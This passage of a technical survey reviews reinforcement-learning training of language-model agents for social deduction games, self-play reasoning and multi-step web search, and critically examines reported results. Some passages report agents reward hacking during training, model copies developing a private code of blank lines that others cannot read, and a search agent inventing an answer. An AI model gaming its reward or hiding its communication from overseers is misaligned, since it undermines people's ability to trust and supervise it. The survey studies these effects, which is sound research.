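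These large gains do not show that intermediate rewards work better than rewards for winning or losing, because the experiment changed both the reward and how much of the game the model controlled. In the six-game experiment, the model controlled a single player, who often lost through other players' mistakes. Here it controlled a whole side, so its own behaviour had much more effect on the result. A win-or-loss reward might also have worked better here than in the six-game experiment. Zhang and colleagues mention preliminary runs in which training with that reward remained unstable, but give no figures for them.

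They treat the win rate as an external test because it was not part of the reward. In Werewolf, though, the villagers already received a reward for each werewolf they voted out, so the team could earn most of the reward for a win one werewolf at a time.

The influence score is also ambiguous when teammates are copies of the same model. It can rise because the copies have learned to agree with one another, which doesn't show that they could persuade anyone else. In a nine-player game with three werewolves, six villagers who vote together can eliminate anyone they choose.

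### Results against nine opponents

The trained villagers then played 100 games of nine-player Werewolf against each of nine other models. They won 96% of games against Qwen3-4B, 94% against Qwen3.7-Max, 72% against Kimi-K2.5, and 81% to 91% against the other six.

With 100 games, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a win rate of 72% and about 4 points for 96%. The gap between Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-4B is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the six results between 87% and 94% are too close to rank.

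A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't report how an untrained team did against the same opponents. Qwen3-4B may play the werewolf role so badly that almost anyone could beat it. Other baselines suggest that training accounts for much of the success, though. The team won only about 10% of its games at the start of training. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that untrained villagers won 20.5% of 200 nine-player games. This rose to 39.0% when software gave the players running estimates of everyone's role. Even 72% is far higher, although the opponents and the exact rules differed.

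The experiment by Gao and colleagues is also a reason to be cautious about attributing wins to better reading. The players' actions seldom matched the estimates they received, with a consistency of about 0.21. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. The higher win rate came with fewer mistakes by the Witch, a villager who can poison a player at night, but Gao and colleagues consider the cause unresolved.

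Night actions probably also mattered in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Against every opponent, the trained team's win rate was higher than the share of werewolves it voted out. Against Kimi-K2.5, it won 72% of games but voted out 62.1% of the werewolves. If a win requires eliminating every werewolf, some must have died in other ways, so the win rate doesn't measure only discussion and voting.

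### Ratings of uncertain origin

Zhang and colleagues also collected ratings of complete games from 1 to 5. The trained team's games averaged 2.52 for overall value, against 1.43 for the untrained team's. In 74 matched pairs, the trained team's game was rated higher in 42, lower in 7 and the same in 25. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

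It is unclear who gave these ratings. Zhang and colleagues attribute all 178 to invited human participants, but they also mention a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponents, and they repeat the analysis without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves. That check makes sense only if a related model gave some of the ratings. A model may have given the 148 ratings in the 74 matched pairs, and people only the other 30. In that case, the statistical tests would include no human ratings, because they use the matched pairs.

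Even if people gave every rating, they judged finished transcripts and did not play against the agents. They could also see the roles and eliminations, so the trained team's wins may have influenced their ratings, although they were told not to give a high score just because the good side won.

### What other researchers found

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a Werewolf agent that differed only in the source of feedback. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on games by expert players, then trained it with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from separate examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For one version, they labelled every action in a won game acceptable and every action in a lost game unacceptable. For the other, they judged each action separately, using written criteria, the other players' votes and a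 stronger model's check of the facts.

The version trained on separate judgements won an average of 54.5% of its games against four other agents, and the version trained on results won 45.8%. The model before KTO won about 50%, so learning from results may have made it slightly worse. If each pairing had 100 games, as in the main tournament, these averages have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A 72-billion-parameter version trained on separate judgements won 12 of 20 games against teams of experienced human players. Twenty games are too few to tell which side was stronger, but they show that the agents could compete with people.

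*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had more success with rewards based on the final result. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played every role in Werewolf against itself. Winners earned 1 and losers earned 0, but players eliminated early kept only 75% of their reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model.

The result still depended on other guidance. The model first learned by imitating human experts, including players from the data that Ye and colleagues had collected. GPT-5 then checked every turn for natural language, reasoning and format, and a turn that failed could not earn a positive reward even in a won game. The researchers also stopped training when too many turns failed. Without these measures, they report, reward hacking easily ruined the training. Rewarding only the final result may therefore be enough to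 improve a model that already plays competently, as long as something else prevents its language from deteriorating.

Jiang and colleagues also describe several behaviours as emergent. For example, werewolves that survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Concealment was therefore associated with survival, but both figures come from the trained model, so they don't show that training made concealment more common.

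Evidence from ordinary conversations is mixed. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains agents for tasks such as negotiation in SOTOPIA, a simulated social environment. It reports that rewarding individual utterances on several dimensions works better than existing approaches, and that both the utterance-level rewards and the multiple dimensions are necessary. Jiang and colleagues trained a model in the same environment with one reward at the end of each conversation, and it outperformed the model from *Sotopia-RL*. But GPT-5 supplied the training rewards for their model and a version of GPT-5 judged the comparison, so the comparison may have favoured their model because it was trained on similar judgements.

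### Writing a strategy into the reward

A designer who rewards intermediate steps must decide in advance what good play looks like, and may be wrong. *RLupus* (2021), an early Werewolf experiment with agents that were not language models, subtracts 5 points when a player dies, although the researchers acknowledge that dying can be a useful strategy. Ye and colleagues consider it unacceptable for werewolves not to attack at night, and treat being voted out as a sign that the player's speech was poor. A villager who told the truth but was voted out by a mistaken group would get the same negative label as one who spoke badly.

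Training can also reward deception directly. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), a werewolf receives a higher reward the better it misleads the good players about its identity. We should therefore expect the trained werewolf to deceive them, though it may tell lies that nobody demonstrated.

Many of the results from Zhang and colleagues need the same qualification. They rewarded their agents for identifying werewolves, getting others to follow their lead and voting werewolves out, so a team that does these things has learned what it was rewarded for. The Assassin's short replies are emergent in a stronger sense, because it was rewarded only for winning. Rewarding only the final result leaves more room for strategies the designer didn't think of, including bad ones, such as sending blank lines to expose the imposter in Among Us.

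Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement may teach conformity, and that rewarding persuasion can make an agent more influential without making the resulting beliefs more accurate. They recommend checking whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. In a game, the rules settle the last question by defining which side should win.

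A compromise is to reward both the intermediate steps and the final result, but give the result much more weight. Xu, Gu and colleagues gave each Werewolf player 300 points for a win and minus 300 for a loss. A villager gained 20 points for a correct vote and lost 20 for a wrong one, and surviving a round earned 5. Three correct votes are worth 60 points, while the difference between winning and losing is 600, so a villager has little reason to pursue correct votes when doing so makes a win less likely. In the persuasion experiment by Liu and colleagues, combining belief rewards with a final reward worked better than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues left the final result out of their joint reward, so it remains unknown whether including it would have made their agents stronger or their training less stable.

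## Choosing opponents and teammates

The same reward can produce different strategies depending on who else is playing. A Werewolf agent rewarded for changing other players' votes will learn to talk differently if those players check every claim than if they believe everything. Researchers can train an agent against fixed opponents, current copies of itself, a pool of its earlier versions, or a mixed population of different agents.

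### Fixed opponents, copies and populations

Training against a fixed opponent makes progress easy to measure, because the opponent doesn't change. But the agent may learn only to exploit that opponent's mistakes. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model at Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed expert and another by self-play, then tested both against strong game-playing programs. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the fixed-opponent version scored 88 when moving first and 42 when moving second, compared with 75 and 32 for the self-play version. In Connect Four, which neither had practised, the fixed-opponent version scored only 20 and 6, compared with 31 and 15 for the self-play version.

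Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on a small poker game against a fixed opponent. It scored exactly zero in all five other games, including a larger poker game. They call this a collapse of strategy, but the model may have stopped producing valid moves, since a weak player would normally score something.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent, so the games stay close. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compares several choices of opponent and finds self-play the most effective. But the agent meets only strategies it uses itself, so it never learns to respond to a bluff it hasn't tried.

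An agent that trains only against its latest copy can also forget how to beat an old strategy once that copy stops using it. Keeping earlier versions in the pool of opponents helps prevent this. But all the versions descend from the same model, so they probably share some blind spots.

A mixed population of different models, prompts and playing styles offers the most variety, but the agent can overfit to the mix. Suppose 90% of the opponents are naive and 10% are careful. A risky bluff that wins 80% of games against naive players and 20% against careful ones wins 74% overall. A cautious strategy that wins 60% against everyone has a lower overall win rate, so training favours the bluff even though it usually loses to careful players.

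*Elo-Evolve* (2026) adjusts the mix of opponents during training by choosing them according to their Elo ratings, the measure of strength used in chess. *PopuLoRA* (2026) reduces the resources a population needs by giving each member a small set of extra weights on top of one shared, frozen model. *Elo-Evolve* improves general replies, and *PopuLoRA* trains models that set problems for one another, so neither method trains agents for social deduction.

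### Why self-play can find a safe strategy in two-player games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In these games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player secures it by choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability.

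Self-play can approach such a strategy if both players keep their regret low. A player's average regret is how much more they would have earned per game by using the best single strategy in hindsight. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

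Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the players' average strategies over all the games so far. The first term is the most anyone could win against $\bar{y}$, and the second is the least $\bar{x}$ could win against anyone. The value of the game lies between them, so as regret shrinks, both average strategies approach the guarantee. The proof adds the two players' regrets, and their actual winnings cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss.

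The result applies to the average strategy, not necessarily to the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version is easy to beat, but the average over a full cycle is the equilibrium strategy. This is another reason to train against earlier versions.

Low regret also requires the algorithm to explore the relevant decisions and estimate their value accurately. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Xu, Gu and colleagues used for their simplified Werewolf game, has this kind of guarantee in two-player zero-sum games. PPO and GRPO have no such guarantee when used to train a large language model, and developers normally deploy the latest weights rather than an average of all versions. The theory therefore supports self-play as a reasonable choice for two-player games but does not guarantee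 how well the resulting agent will play.

### Why teammates and talk remove the guarantee

Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel (2026), in *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game*, illustrate the problem with a small team game. Two teammates and an opponent each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The opponent loses whatever the team wins. In one version of the game, the team's winnings are:

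| Teammates' choices | Opponent chooses 0 | Opponent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0, player 2 chooses 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Player 1 chooses 1, player 2 chooses 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both choose the same | 0 | 0 |

If the teammates could secretly share a random number, they could switch between the first two rows without clashing. Using the first row 60% of the time would guarantee them an average of 4.8. When they have to choose independently, they can guarantee at most 4, by always using the first row.

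Always using the second row is also an equilibrium, although it earns only 3 once the opponent responds. Neither teammate can do better by switching alone, because both would then choose the same number and win nothing. Aristi Reina and colleagues found that replicator dynamics, a standard model in which successful strategies become more common, can settle on this worse equilibrium.

The game also shows why agents from separate training runs may fail when paired. Suppose one pair has learned to use the first row and another pair the second. If player 1 from the second pair joins player 2 from the first, both choose 1 and the team wins nothing. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies from different runs are interchangeable.

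With three or more independent sides, the proof fails at an earlier step, because one player's loss is not necessarily a particular opponent's gain. Two players can combine against a third, who may have no strategy that protects against them.

Talk adds another set of conventions, because messages in game theory have no built-in meaning. If players truthfully declare their cards as "gold" or "fire" in one equilibrium, there is another in which they swap the two words. A language model starts with ordinary English, but copies that train together can still develop a private code. The Among Us crewmates used blank lines as such a code until Sarkar and colleagues added a frozen teammate. Hidden roles make coordination even harder. Aristi Reina and colleagues call it an open problem to find strong strategies for two teams that can communicate and have unknown roles.

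### SPIRAL and a separate baseline for each role

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play where the theory is most favourable, in two-player zero-sum games. They wanted to know whether competition improves reasoning outside games. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion parameters and no instruction training. It played three text games:

- Tic-Tac-Toe, where both players see the whole board
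- Kuhn Poker, a tiny poker game with three cards, in which each player sees only their own
- Simple Negotiation, where players trade resources that they value differently

The model played both sides with the same weights, and on each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move. It was rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training ran for 400 steps, with 128 samples per step and no KL penalty, and took about 25 hours on eight GPUs.

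Sharing one policy creates a problem when the roles are unequal. Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of games and loses the rest. Their average reward is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = +0.4,$$

and the other player's is −0.4. The average over both roles is always zero in a zero-sum game, so a common baseline would be zero. The first player's moves would then have an average advantage of +0.4. Updates would tend to reinforce whatever the model wrote in that role, including its poor moves, because it had been lucky enough to move first.

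SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline $b$ for each role in each game and updates it after every result $R$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = 0.95\, b_{\text{old}} + 0.05\, R, \qquad A = R - b_{\text{new}}.$$

Starting from zero, the first player's baseline would reach about 0.37 after 50 games and then stay close to 0.4. Ignoring the small effect of the latest result on $b$, a win in the favoured role then has an advantage of +0.6 and a loss has an advantage of −1.4. In the weaker role, the advantages are +1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss. The advantages average zero in each role, so an update depends on whether the model did better or worse than usual in that role.

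Separate baselines, like any baseline, only reduce noise, but this mattered a great deal in SPIRAL's experiments. Without them, the model gradually stopped reasoning, its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With them, its responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

### How much SPIRAL's gains owe to learning the format

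Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight tests of mathematics and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the training games contained questions from those tests. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%. But the base model had never learned to follow instructions, and it might have improved simply by learning to reason at length and put its answer in the right place, so the comparisons matter as much as the overall gain.

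Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model. This also teaches the format, and it raised the average to 39.7%. The average with self-play was 4.8 points higher. On two of the tests, they also gave the untrained model worked examples, which should reduce any problem with the format. The self-play model still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher.

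Other results suggest that part of the gain came from better basic instruction-following. The untrained model won only 17.5% of Tic-Tac-Toe games and 21.5% of Kuhn Poker games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player who moved at random, probably because it made many invalid moves. Across six games, three of them new to it, self-play raised its average win rate from 18.7% to 59.5%. An instruction-trained model that had not practised these games won 57.6%.

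Models that already followed instructions also gained less on the reasoning tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved by 1.4. Two 8-billion-parameter models without instruction training improved by 10.1 and 8.0. The difference fits the idea that self-play partly replaces ordinary instruction training, though the reasoning model also had less room to improve.

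Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to reasoning habits that appear in both games and mathematics. GPT-4.1 detected case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. It detected expected-value calculations in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit their explanation but don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

They also trained against fixed opponents, which led to smaller gains. Training against random players collapsed. An agent can beat a random player largely by making legal moves, so the collapse is some evidence that learning the rules is not enough, but a collapsed run is a poor control. A cleaner test would keep the games and amount of training the same but reward the model only for making valid moves and putting its answer in the right place.

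### Adding cooperation, filtering the reasoning and generating games

MARSHAL, by Yuan and colleagues, extends self-play to cooperation by adding a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Like SPIRAL, it compares rewards within each role, but it also gives each turn its own advantage, based on the rewards from that turn onwards. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, could already reason and follow instructions.

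Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's games but filtered which reasoning the updates reinforce. GPT-4 scores how abstract the reasoning is ($\varphi$, from 0 to 1) and how well it develops during the game ($\psi$, from −1 to 1). The new advantage is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \varphi A + 0.2\,\psi.$$

If a win has an advantage of +0.6, the filter keeps the full advantage for abstract reasoning and removes it for reasoning tied to the game, such as "King beats Queen". After a loss with an advantage of −1.4, abstract reasoning gets the full penalty and game-specific reasoning gets none, before adding the term for development. The filter therefore concentrates both rewards and penalties on abstract reasoning.

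*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increases the number of training games. A language model writes the rules and code for a new game inside a fixed template that controls rewards and hidden information. A second model writes its own code from the same rules, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions produce different results. This produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three have 336 variants. The trained model first learns to imitate Qwen3-32B playing these games against itself, then trains through self-play.

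The four studies report the following averages, except that the row for Stratagem covers one mathematics competition:

| Study and test | Before training | After training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, eight tests | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 (imitating expert games) |
| Yuan and colleagues, seven tests, model alone | 60.7 | 62.8 | 63.8 (SPIRAL) |
| Yuan and colleagues, same tests, debating agents | 72.5 | 76.0 | 73.4 (SPIRAL) |
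| Yuan and colleagues, same tests, cooperating agents | 79.1 | 82.2 | 80.1 (SPIRAL) |
| Feng and colleagues, AMC-23 | 50 | 60 | 45 (SPIRAL, repeated) |
| Li and colleagues, thirteen tests | 45.5 | 64.9 | 62.5 (SPIRAL's games, with imitation first) |

MARSHAL's advantage appeared only when several copies of the model worked on a question together. Practice with other players might be expected to improve such work, but the gains are small. The largest, 10 points on a mathematics competition, is three more correct answers out of 30. Yuan and colleagues also argue that competitive games help debating agents and cooperative games help cooperating ones. But the model trained only on poker scored 81.5% among cooperating agents, the same as the model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game.

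Stratagem's lead over SPIRAL depends on a weak result for SPIRAL. When Feng and colleagues repeated SPIRAL's training, the trained model scored below the starting model on AMC-23. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same test with the same starting model. Stratagem's scores of 60% on AMC-23 and 76% on MATH500, another mathematics test, are slightly below SPIRAL's published 61.6% and 78.2%. The test settings differed, but these figures give little reason to think that the filter improves on SPIRAL at its best.

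Most of GameSmith's improvement came from imitating Qwen3-32B, which raised the average from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play added only 2.4 points, and between 0.3 and 2.8 points on three other models. On all four models, examples from the new games worked better than examples from SPIRAL's three. With the number of examples held constant, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. Examples from ordinary reasoning problems did nearly as well as games on the main model, at 60.8%, and better on one of the others.

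Li and colleagues also tested the format on its own by removing the reasoning from the game records. The average fell to 28.8%, far below the untrained model's. Game moves and a fixed answer format are therefore not enough, but the control also trained the model to answer without reasoning, which may have hidden any benefit from the format.

With hundreds of variants, SPIRAL's separate baselines become unreliable because each one rests on only a few games. GameSmith instead combines recent results with a prediction based on the game's rules and size:

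$$b = \frac{K\bar{R} + 4m}{K + 4}.$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average result of the $K$ other games in the batch with the same rules, size and role, and $m$ is the prediction. If four other games average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. GameSmith also subtracts a simple estimate of how good the current position is. On the main model, this method reached 64.9%, compared with 62.7% for SPIRAL's baselines on the same games.

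### Testing an agent with players it has not met

A win rate in self-play is a poor measure of an agent's strength. Throughout SPIRAL's training, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the challenge kept growing, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

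The simplest alternative is to test the agent against opponents it never trained with. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports a small test of an agent that had trained against a frozen copy of itself in a hider-and-seeker game. Over 50 rounds, it won by about 27 points against an opponent that simply repeated winning choices and changed losing ones. It roughly tied with a stronger opponent and lost to GPT-5.4 by about 11 points. The first result alone would have made the agent look strong. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran a broader test of their Werewolf villagers, against nine different models, but none of those models had trained to beat the villagers.

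A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new adversary to defeat it. Aristi Reina and colleagues did this in Temple of Terror, a hidden-role card game in which attackers try to uncover gold cards and defenders try to uncover fire cards. Players say which cards they hold, and may lie, then choose whose card to uncover next. The agent consisted of small neural networks trained by regret minimization, without a language model.

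| Agent's role | Against random players | Against common human tactics | Against a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 93.8% | 57.0% | 31.4% |
| Attacker | 74.7% | 39.2% | 25.7% |

The last column shows how much an adversary trained against the agent can exploit it. The agent may be more exploitable than this, because the adversaries were trained with PPO and a better method might find more weaknesses. Running the same test on a language-model agent would take much longer, since the adversary would need many games against a slow opponent.

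Testing with unfamiliar teammates requires several separate training runs. Researchers can pair agents from different runs and compare their scores with those of pairs from the same run. If the mixed pairs score much lower, each run has developed its own conventions, like the two pairs in the number game. The Hanabi scores in *MARSHAL* come only from copies of the model playing together, so they don't show whether it can cooperate with other teammates.

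People are unfamiliar as both opponents and teammates, but experiments with them tend to be small. Aristi Reina and colleagues ran nine games of Temple of Terror at a university event, in which an untrained language model filled some of the seats. Model attackers won 60% of the time and human attackers 52%. Nine games are too few to rank models against humans, especially since teammates share a result.

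### Game solvers without a language model

Temple of Terror also allows a limited comparison between regret minimization and language models. When attacking against random defenders, the regret-based agent won 75% of its games, while three agents built by prompting language models won between 32% and 48%. Random attackers won 6% of games against the regret-based defenders and 20% to 39% against the language models. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games.

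These results show only that the regret-based agent was better at exploiting random play. Aristi Reina and colleagues had not completed the matches between it and the language models. The models had also not been trained in the game. The researchers were still working on their plan to train a small model with GRPO against a pool of regret-based agents and earlier versions of itself.

The regret-based agent also faced a simpler problem. It chose from seven ways of declaring its cards, such as telling the truth or hiding the gold, and did not have to understand or write free conversation. It performed best when the researchers required the attackers to declare their cards truthfully. The researchers tried to get truthful declarations to emerge through learning alone, but failed.

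## Training a model to search in many steps

A developer training a search agent chooses the questions, the search tool and the rule for marking answers, but no opponents, because a search engine doesn't bluff or adapt to the agent. Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) uses a simple question set, search tool and marking rule. Later systems kept its basic loop but added harder questions, more flexible marking and ways to handle much longer rollouts.

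### The Search-R1 loop

In a short prompt at the start of each rollout, Jin and colleagues tell the model that it should reason whenever it receives new information, may search as often as it wants, and should give a brief answer once it needs no more information. The model puts its reasoning, queries and answer between different markers. They don't tell it to split up a question or check what it finds.

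When the model writes the marker that closes a query, the software pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine, and inserts the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model then continues writing. It is limited to four actions, which in the published rollouts allows up to four searches and a final answer. A loss mask excludes the inserted passages from the training loss.

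The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. It includes no bonus for good queries or correct format and no penalty for harmful queries. The researchers avoided using a second model to grade the answers because of its cost and because training can be sensitive to the exact form of such a reward.

The training questions come from two public datasets. Natural Questions contains mostly simple factual questions, while HotpotQA contains questions that require information from more than one article. Training took 500 steps, with batches of 512, on eight graphics processors. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that trains the model with GRPO, also without demonstrations of how to reason.

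Exact matching takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it can reject a reasonable answer. One test question was about the title of Weezer's first album. The agent found a page describing the album as self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". It scored 0 because the stored answer was "The Blue Album".

### One question in two rollouts

In one of the published rollouts, the agent gets a two-step question about where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. It searches for the distributor and finds Empire Distribution. It then searches for that company's location, reads that it is headquartered in San Francisco, and answers "San Francisco, California". This matches the correct answer and earns a reward of 1.

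Suppose that in another rollout the agent makes the same first search but then guesses "New York City". It scores 0.

Jin and colleagues mainly used PPO, with settings that make an action's advantage the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that action, apart from the KL penalty:

$$A_t = R - V(h_t).$$

With invented but plausible predictions, the two rollouts would produce these advantages:

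| Action | Critic's prediction | Successful rollout | Failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the distributor | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Search for the company's location | 0.6 | +0.4 | not taken |
| Guess "New York City" | 0.6 | not taken | −0.6 |
| Answer "San Francisco, California" | 0.9 | +0.1 | not taken |

The update reinforces the first search in one rollout and discourages the same query in the other. As with GRPO, such errors tend to even out over many rollouts. The clearest difference comes after the agent has learned the company's name. At that point, the update makes searching again more likely and guessing less likely, even though nobody demonstrated a two-step search.

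One of the trained agent's failures shows how poorly this can distribute blame. The question asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*. The agent correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal, then searched for a film with both men and got a general page about Cochran. It repeated the query and got the same page. It then searched for a film directed by Sam Peckinpah, whom no earlier result had mentioned, and gave his name as the answer. The reference answer was Louis King.

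In training, a rollout like this would discourage all four searches, including the useful first one. If the critic was already predicting a reward close to zero by the time the agent brought in Peckinpah, the penalty for inventing him would also be close to zero, and the first search would be penalised more than the invention.

### How much training improved on plain retrieval

Jin and colleagues compared their agent with several simpler uses of the same 7-billion-parameter model family. In retrieval without training, the system searches once with the original question, and an untrained model answers from the passages. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches on three datasets of mostly single-step questions and four of multi-step questions.

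| Method | Single-step | Multi-step | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no search | 22.7 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| Retrieval without training | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 34.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |

The gain over plain retrieval was about twice as large on multi-step questions as on single-step ones, as one would expect if the agent had learned to use one result to write the next query. Training also teaches the model to phrase answers as the datasets do, which raises exact-match scores. The model trained without search had learned this too, yet it scored 15.5 points less than Search-R1. The comparison lacks a useful control, a model trained to answer after a single fixed search, which would separate the effect of reading passages better from that of searching better.

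Unlike the larger model, the 3-billion-parameter base model benefited from training with search almost only on single-step questions. On multi-step questions it averaged 17.4%, slightly less than the 18.7% it averaged when trained without search. A version already trained to follow instructions averaged 25.3%, so a weak starting model can probably learn to search once without learning to search several times in sequence.

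Returning more text from each search didn't always help. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% when each search returned one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage often misses the answer, while five bring in irrelevant text, and the agent may then learn to ignore its search results.

### Making questions that need many searches

Deep research systems work on questions that take dozens of searches on the live web. Most are commercial products whose developers publish little about their training. An exception is an open agent from Alibaba, which *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025) describes in detail. The agent has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token.

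HotpotQA questions are too easy for this purpose, and people take a long time to write harder ones, so the Tongyi team generate them automatically. Their software follows links between facts on the web to build a network of people, places and events. It picks a small part of the network, turns it into a question and answer, and makes the question vaguer. For example, "Who directed *Black Orpheus*?" could become a question about the director of a 1950s film set in a South American port. The agent must identify the film before it can find the director.

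One of the team's own example questions begins with an unnamed military officer who was also a governor in western North America. The next clues are a mineral discovery, a commemorative coin, a war and two reorganisations of his unit, which is also unnamed. The answer is the regiment that took part in an exchange with that unit in the 1930s.

Vague questions are more likely to have several correct answers, so the team use a formal description of each question to look for shortcuts and verify its answer. These checks miss some errors. One published example asks for the percentage change in a chemical bond's length and the orbital interaction responsible. The stored answer omits the percentage and names an interaction involving a silicon–carbon bond, which neither molecule in the question contains.

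Before reinforcement learning begins, the team runs the model on each question several times and discards those it always or never answers correctly, because these produce no advantages. This should also remove many questions whose stored answer is wrong, since the model will rarely give the same wrong answer. As the agent improves, the software replaces questions that have become too easy with ones that used to be too hard.

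### Learning from demonstrations before learning from scores

The Tongyi agent is trained in two other ways before reinforcement learning. The first is "mid-training", in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of synthetic agent transcripts. These include examples of dividing up a problem, choosing a first action, drawing conclusions from search results and picking among possible next steps. The agent then learns to imitate successful transcripts from strong open models. More than a fifth of these demonstrations are longer than 32,000 tokens and contain more than ten tool calls.

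The team then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They exclude some failed rollouts from the update, such as those that reached the length limit before giving an answer, because training on every failure could make the model collapse. This means the model isn't directly penalised for searching too long in those rollouts. Finally, they average the weights of several versions of the model that have different strengths.

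Training on the live web is less reliable than training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, because search services can be slow, return different results from one day to the next or fail completely. If a service fails during a rollout, the agent may score 0 even though its queries were good, and the update will then discourage those queries. The team's software stores earlier results, retries failed calls and switches to a backup service when necessary. The team also tests new training methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia first, where the reward rose in much the same way as on the live web.

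The Tongyi team conclude that good data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. This is plausible, but they base it on their experience of building the system and don't report an experiment comparing the three.

### Marking answers in free-form text

Exact matching becomes less practical as answers get longer. An agent that answers "San Francisco" when the stored answer is "San Francisco, California" probably understood the question but would score 0.

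A simple alternative is the F1 score, calculated over words. Both words in "San Francisco" appear in the three-word stored answer, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and the F1 score is 0.8. This gives partial credit for partial answers, but "Weezer" would still get no credit when the stored answer is "The Blue Album".

Another language model can instead judge whether two answers mean the same thing. For its benchmark results, the Tongyi team used GPT-4o to grade answers on BrowseComp and other models to grade other tests. This method handles differences in wording well, but the judge can make mistakes, so it works best when the answer is short and the judge can compare it with the correct one.

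Deep research systems usually deliver a report, not just an answer. The Tongyi agent's training reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't directly reward representing sources accurately in the rest of the report. The team list the fidelity of reports as something they still want to improve.

### Long histories and parallel searches

A long investigation can produce more text than fits in a model's context. The Tongyi agent may make up to 128 tool calls with a context limit of about 128,000 tokens. If it made all 128 calls, it would have an average of only about 1,000 tokens for each call's reasoning, query and result.

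The team solves this by having the agent keep a running summary. At each step, the model receives only the question, the current summary, its last action and the result. It writes a new summary and chooses its next action, and the software discards the rest. This lets the agent continue for much longer, but it loses any detail it leaves out of the summary unless it searches for it again.

The token limit during training also affects how the agent searches. The Tongyi team trained the same kind of agent with limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on questions chosen to suit the largest limit. Rollouts grew longer under the 64,000-token limit and shorter under the 32,000-token limit. The agent with the 32,000-token limit earned less reward, but it learned to search more directly and use fewer words. Training therefore doesn't always produce long investigations, and their length depends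 partly on the token limit and the questions.

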